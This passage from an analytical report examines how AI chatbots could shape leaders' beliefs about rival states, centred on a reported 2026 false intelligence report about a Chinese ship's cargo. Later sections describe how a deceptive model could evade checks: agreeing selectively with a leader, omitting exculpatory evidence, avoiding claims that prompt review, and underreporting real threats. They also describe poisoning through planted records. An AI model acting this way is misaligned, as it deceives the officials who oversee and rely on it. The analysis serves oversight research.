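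The more likely danger is that a leader will use a chatbot to confirm those instincts. Suppose a leader is right about yes-or-no questions 80% of the time and believes a chatbot is equally accurate and reaches its answers independently. When the two agree, the leader could reasonably be about 94% sure. But if the chatbot agrees with whatever view the question implies, the leader should still be only 80% sure. A deceptive model could exploit this by agreeing when the leader's suspicion suited its aim and raising reasonable doubts when it didn't.

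So the reply is plausible for some leaders, but nobody has shown that it is true of any particular one. The objection is stronger against the President's Daily Brief, which competes with everything else a leader hears. According to The Cipher Brief, policymakers now take in intelligence alongside operational updates, public reporting and social media. A chatbot has an advantage over the daily brief because the leader chose to ask it.

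### Grading the two routes

AI used by the brief's writers gets a partial grade for closeness to top-level briefings. Its output probably feeds into articles in the brief, but this is inferred from the CIA's tools, and there is no documented case of a president reading or hearing a model's words in the brief. Among the chatbot cases, Kristersson's gets a full grade because a head of government read the output himself. Kyle and Taylor were senior, but neither belonged to the leadership as defined here.

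| Condition | AI behind the daily brief | Chatbots that leaders consult |
|---|---|---|
| Broad data access | Partial: probably much of the CIA's material | Absent: public information and whatever the leader types |
| Persistence across tasks | Unclear: no public data on how often the authors use AI | Partial: repeated use by one person |
| Authorship of finished products | Unclear: the CIA plans AI drafting, but may exclude the brief | Absent: the chatbot gives advice, though nobody edits it |
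| No independent corroboration | Probably absent: analysts and editors check the articles, though agencies now share less | Up to full: nobody has to check the answer, though leaders have other advisers |
| Closeness to top-level briefings | Partial, by inference | Full in the Swedish case, though not on a question known to concern an adversary |

A chatbot on a top-secret network could combine the strengths of both routes. The Pentagon plans to put leading models on such networks, where a general or defence secretary with access could ask one directly what the latest intercepts meant. The answer might arrive hours before the analysts' assessment, and would draw on secret material the official had no time to read.

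## The false report about a Chinese ship, spring 2026

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a chatbot gave an American intelligence analyst a wrong answer about the cargo of a Chinese ship. The answer became an official report, and the US military prepared to board the ship. CNN first reported the incident on 18 September in Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026), which cites four unnamed sources. Nothing suggests that the chatbot was deceptive, but the incident is the clearest public example of a military's reporting system passing on an AI model's false claim about another state.

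### What CNN's sources described

The analyst worked in Hawaii at Special Operations Command Pacific, the headquarters for American special forces in the Pacific, and was looking at intelligence about the ship's manifest (its list of cargo). According to the summary in *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error* (Mehta, 2026), the analyst asked a chatbot about this intelligence. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications) from government files, and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn this conclusion into a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

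Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces passages of CNN's story in which all four sources described plans to intercept the ship. Two said that armed personnel were preparing to board, and two, including one of those, said that military aircraft were in the air. Just before the operation, officials looked into the report more closely and found that the analyst had produced it with AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They called off the operation, and the ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

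The Pentagon and the analyst's command declined to comment, according to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026). US Central Command, which runs American forces in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

Many other outlets repeated the story within days, but they relied on CNN's sources, so their reports don't independently confirm it. At least one also introduced a mistake. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* says the analyst discovered that AI had generated the report, whereas CNN says other officials discovered it.

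Four people described the basic sequence of events, which makes it fairly credible, though outsiders can't tell whether each of them learned of it separately. One source called the report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war". The claim about war is that person's guess about how China would have reacted, and it may be exaggerated. Brittiney V's newsletter post *“Entirely False” Cargo Identification* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that American special forces boarded a vessel in the Indian Ocean in November 2025, seized Chinese-made components that officials thought were bound for Iran's missile programme, and let the vessel go. No war followed, but she doesn't describe that vessel as Chinese, and the United States was not yet at war with Iran.

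### What is still unknown

CNN couldn't determine whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government tool, but the difference may be small. A former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are mostly copies of commercial products with cosmetic changes.

No account names the chatbot the analyst used. It probably wasn't one on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot website, because the models there are cleared only for unclassified data and this chatbot used secret intercepts. If the analyst broke that rule, the model was probably Google's Gemini, since Vincent reports that ChatGPT and Grok arrived on the site at the end of August. Anthropic's Claude is more plausible, because the Pentagon relied on it for classified work early in 2026 and took months to remove it, but the analyst could have used something else.

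It is also unclear how the chatbot got the intercepts. If it searched the government's files by itself, it had quite broad access and could choose what to use. If the analyst pasted in a few intercepts, the chatbot saw only what the analyst had already found.

CNN couldn't find out what the ship was carrying. The cargo may have had both civilian and nuclear uses, as vacuum pumps do, since food packers and uranium enrichment plants both need them. In that case the error was a bad judgement about a real item, and only someone who knew about pumps could have caught it. If instead the chatbot added an item that wasn't on the manifest, anyone who opened the manifest could have caught the error.

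Nobody has said publicly how high the report went. Boarding a Chinese ship is serious enough that the defence secretary or the White House probably had to approve the plan, or at least knew about it, but this is an inference.

### From a manifest to aircraft in the air

The chatbot's mistake was convincing partly because the chatbot had access to two kinds of data. A conclusion that cites both public shipping information and a secret intercept appears to have two sources supporting it, but neither source seems to have mentioned nuclear components. The chatbot made that connection itself, so the claim rested on one unchecked inference. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) reports that Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, recommended the traditional practice of checking information against multiple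 sources. That is good advice, but a reader who only counted the sources cited for the chatbot's claim might have thought this check had already been done.

The analyst was the first person who could have stopped the error, by checking which line of the manifest supported the chatbot's conclusion. The analyst either didn't check, or checked and still believed the chatbot. Automation bias or the wartime workload could explain either.

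Even an accurate chatbot will produce mostly false alarms when it looks for something rare. Suppose analysts use one to screen 10,000 ships' manifests, and one of those ships is carrying nuclear weapons components. If the chatbot always spots that ship but wrongly flags one harmless ship in 1,000, it will flag about 11 ships, ten of them harmless. A flag would then be a good reason to investigate a ship, but not to board it. A flag on the Chinese ship would be more likely to be correct if the analyst already had grounds to suspect it, but no account mentions any.

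The analyst's use of AI to write the report at least partly met the condition of authorship. A second reader could have caught the mistake before the report left the command. No such reader appears in any of the accounts, though one may have reviewed the report and approved it.

Distance probably made the next check harder. The report came from a headquarters in Hawaii, and the ship was in the Middle East. Officers planning the operation couldn't ask the analyst in person how the conclusion came about, and they may not have known how the analyst's office usually worked. According to The Jerusalem Post, several officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different AI tools under different orders and safety standards.

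As far as anyone has disclosed, no one independently corroborated the report at this stage either. A nuclear equipment specialist at the US Energy Department could have reviewed the list of goods, and the agency that intercepted the communications could have confirmed their contents. Commanders instead treated the report as accurate and started planning, according to The Maritime Executive.

The claim was also easy to believe because the United States was fighting Iran partly over its nuclear ambitions, and US forces had found Chinese-made military components at sea only months before. Officers would probably have been more suspicious if the chatbot had reported the same components on a ship from a friendly country such as Norway.

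A closer look at the intelligence just before the boarding finally caught the error. No account explains what prompted that look. It may have been a routine step before such operations, which would give the military a fairly dependable last defence against these errors, or the military may have been lucky that one official had a doubt. Even routine reviews can fail, since officials looked at the school in Minab several times as a target without catching the outdated entry.

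People took part at every stage, so a rule requiring a "human in the loop" would have changed nothing. Brittiney V quotes one of CNN's sources as saying there is "no real guidance" on how human involvement will prevent civilian casualties or attacks on friendly forces. According to Raw Story's *‘Truly alarming’* (2026), the journalist Patty Nieberg wrote that the danger came from people "too lazy to check". That may be fair to the analyst, but it is less fair to the officers who received the report, because they could not tell that it needed more checking than any other.

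### How the standard format hid the chatbot

The finished document was "formatted like any other" intelligence report. Military readers handle many of these, and when they see the familiar layout, they generally expect that a trained person has looked at the evidence, chosen the wording carefully and put an office's name to it.

Readers could once reasonably assume that someone had thought about the content of a report in the right format. Writing one took training and time, and a person who had spent an hour on it had probably noticed what the evidence did and didn't support. A language model can produce the same layout in seconds, so the format no longer shows that anyone has thought about the content, but readers will take longer to stop relying on it.

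Reformatting also removes information. In a chat window, an analyst can see the question, the answer and any hedging, and can ask the model what it relied on. The officers who received the report presumably saw none of that. If the analyst had asked "could any of this be used in a nuclear weapons programme?", a "yes" would mean little, because it is true of many industrial goods. The same answer would look like a finding under an official heading. CNN hasn't published the analyst's question, so this is only one way the error could have happened.

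A label would have helped if it had described the chatbot's part in the analysis. A note that AI had helped with formatting would have been true but would not have helped. A label like the satellite imagery agency's could have told commanders that a chatbot had identified the cargo, and they might then have opened the manifest on the first day.

### What a deceptive model would have done differently

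Some checks would work against a deceptive model as well as a careless one. Officials could read the original manifest, ask the collecting agency what the intercepts contained, or have someone inspect the cargo at the next port. These checks compare the claim with evidence that the model didn't produce, so they would fail only if the model could alter that evidence or had chosen a claim that the evidence couldn't refute.

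A deceptive model would try to choose such a claim. It might wait for a ship that really was carrying 40 vacuum pumps, cite a real intercept in which the exporter mentions a military customer, and leave out the invoice showing that these pumps were for a dairy. Officials who rechecked the manifest would find the pumps, and a nuclear specialist would confirm that enrichment plants use them. To catch the deception, someone would have to look for an invoice they didn't know existed.

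Asking the chatbot the same question again can expose a careless error but not a deliberate one, because a deceptive model would give the same answer again. If a model misidentifies a cargo at random one time in ten, the chance that it repeats the mistake in both of two further attempts is 1%. Real errors repeat more often, since the same confusing wording can cause the same mistake each time.

Discovering that AI was involved would also become less useful. In the spring, it seems to have given officials a reason to distrust the report. Once analysts use AI for nearly everything, knowing that a chatbot helped write a report will barely help officials judge whether it is true.

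The biggest difference is in what prompts a check. Officials examined this report closely when they were about to act on it. If they look this hard only before operations, and one false report in 50 leads to an operation, the other 49 will stay in the files uncorrected. A model used to distort a leadership's view of China would therefore be more likely to succeed if it avoided claims that prompt an operation. For example, it could write that Chinese ships had "probably" carried suspicious goods on several earlier voyages, once it was too late to inspect the cargo.

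A model in the same position could also lie in the other direction, describing a real shipment of nuclear components as farm machinery. Nobody would then plan a boarding, so there would be no final check like the one that exposed the error in the spring. This lie would be harder to detect than a false alarm, though it would fail if another analyst was following the ship from separate sources.

An outside party could get a similar result by planting a false shipping record where the chatbot would find it. Even if officials catch a false alarm, it can create the doubt that worried the special operations leader Frank Bradley. An officer who remembers it may be slower to believe the next report of a nuclear shipment.

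### What followed

The accounts published in the first days after CNN's story mention no inquiry, punishment or new rule. This is weak evidence that there was none, because the incident was already months old by then and the military could have investigated it and changed its procedures without announcing it.

According to The Maritime Executive, CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and that the military has no standard joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes when it identifies and selects targets. The sources didn't say how many earlier errors there were or describe them, so it is unclear whether the ship report was a rare error or one of many that reached different stages before being caught, with this one getting furthest. The lack of joint guidelines is easier to believe because it fits what other officials said about differing standards.

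President Trump announced on the day of CNN's story that he would bar the network's reporters from the White House. The CNN anchor Jake Tapper appeared to connect the two but wrote that he wasn't sure which story had upset the president.

The Chinese response in the early coverage came from commentators. Shen Yi of Fudan University told the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, that the two countries needed ways to stop technical failures from becoming security crises and could build them without sharing algorithms or military models. Feng, who wrote the article, quotes no Chinese government official. The newspaper has an interest in making the American military look reckless, but Shen's proposal is sensible. A direct line to Beijing would have let American officials ask about the cargo. They would have had little reason to believe the answer, but a quick offer to let someone inspect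 the ship would have been hard to dismiss.

### Whether it changed anyone's view of China

The report gave military commanders a false belief about one ship. No public evidence shows that it changed what President Trump or his closest advisers thought China wanted. Trump was due to receive Chinese leader Xi Jinping in Washington on 24 September. This suggests that the false alarm did no obvious lasting damage, though governments often meet rivals they deeply distrust.

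If the false belief about the ship's cargo had lasted, it could have led to a broader belief about China. The accounts don't name the country whose weapons programme was supposed to receive the components, but China already has nuclear weapons, so readers of the report presumably thought of Iran. A president who believed that China was supplying nuclear components to a country he was fighting might well have revised his view of Chinese intentions, much as Carter revised his view of the Soviet Union after it invaded Afghanistan. The claim was corrected before the operation, and it isn't known whether the president ever heard it.

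A correction may not reach everyone who read the original. The accounts don't mention whether the command formally withdrew the report or told each recipient that it was wrong. If the report stayed in the government's files, as the known fabricator's report on Iraq did, another chatbot could cite it as evidence about Chinese shipping.

The grades below describe the chatbot's position when the analyst used it and the report circulated.

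| Condition | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Broad data access | Partial | It used public information and secret intercepts, but for one analyst at one command |
| Persistence across tasks | Absent | The accounts describe one analysis and one report |
| Authorship of finished products | Partial | AI supplied the conclusion and helped write the report, but a person directed it and sent it out |
| No independent corroboration | Full at first, then absent | Planning began without any known check, and a late review caught the error |
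| Closeness to top-level briefings | Unclear, probably partial | Commanders acted on the report, but nobody has disclosed whether it reached the leadership |

Persistence is graded absent, but this didn't limit the report's effect, because commanders needed to believe it only long enough to launch an operation. The grade for closeness is the least certain. It would be partial if the defence secretary approved the plan after a summary from his staff, and full if he or the president read the report itself.
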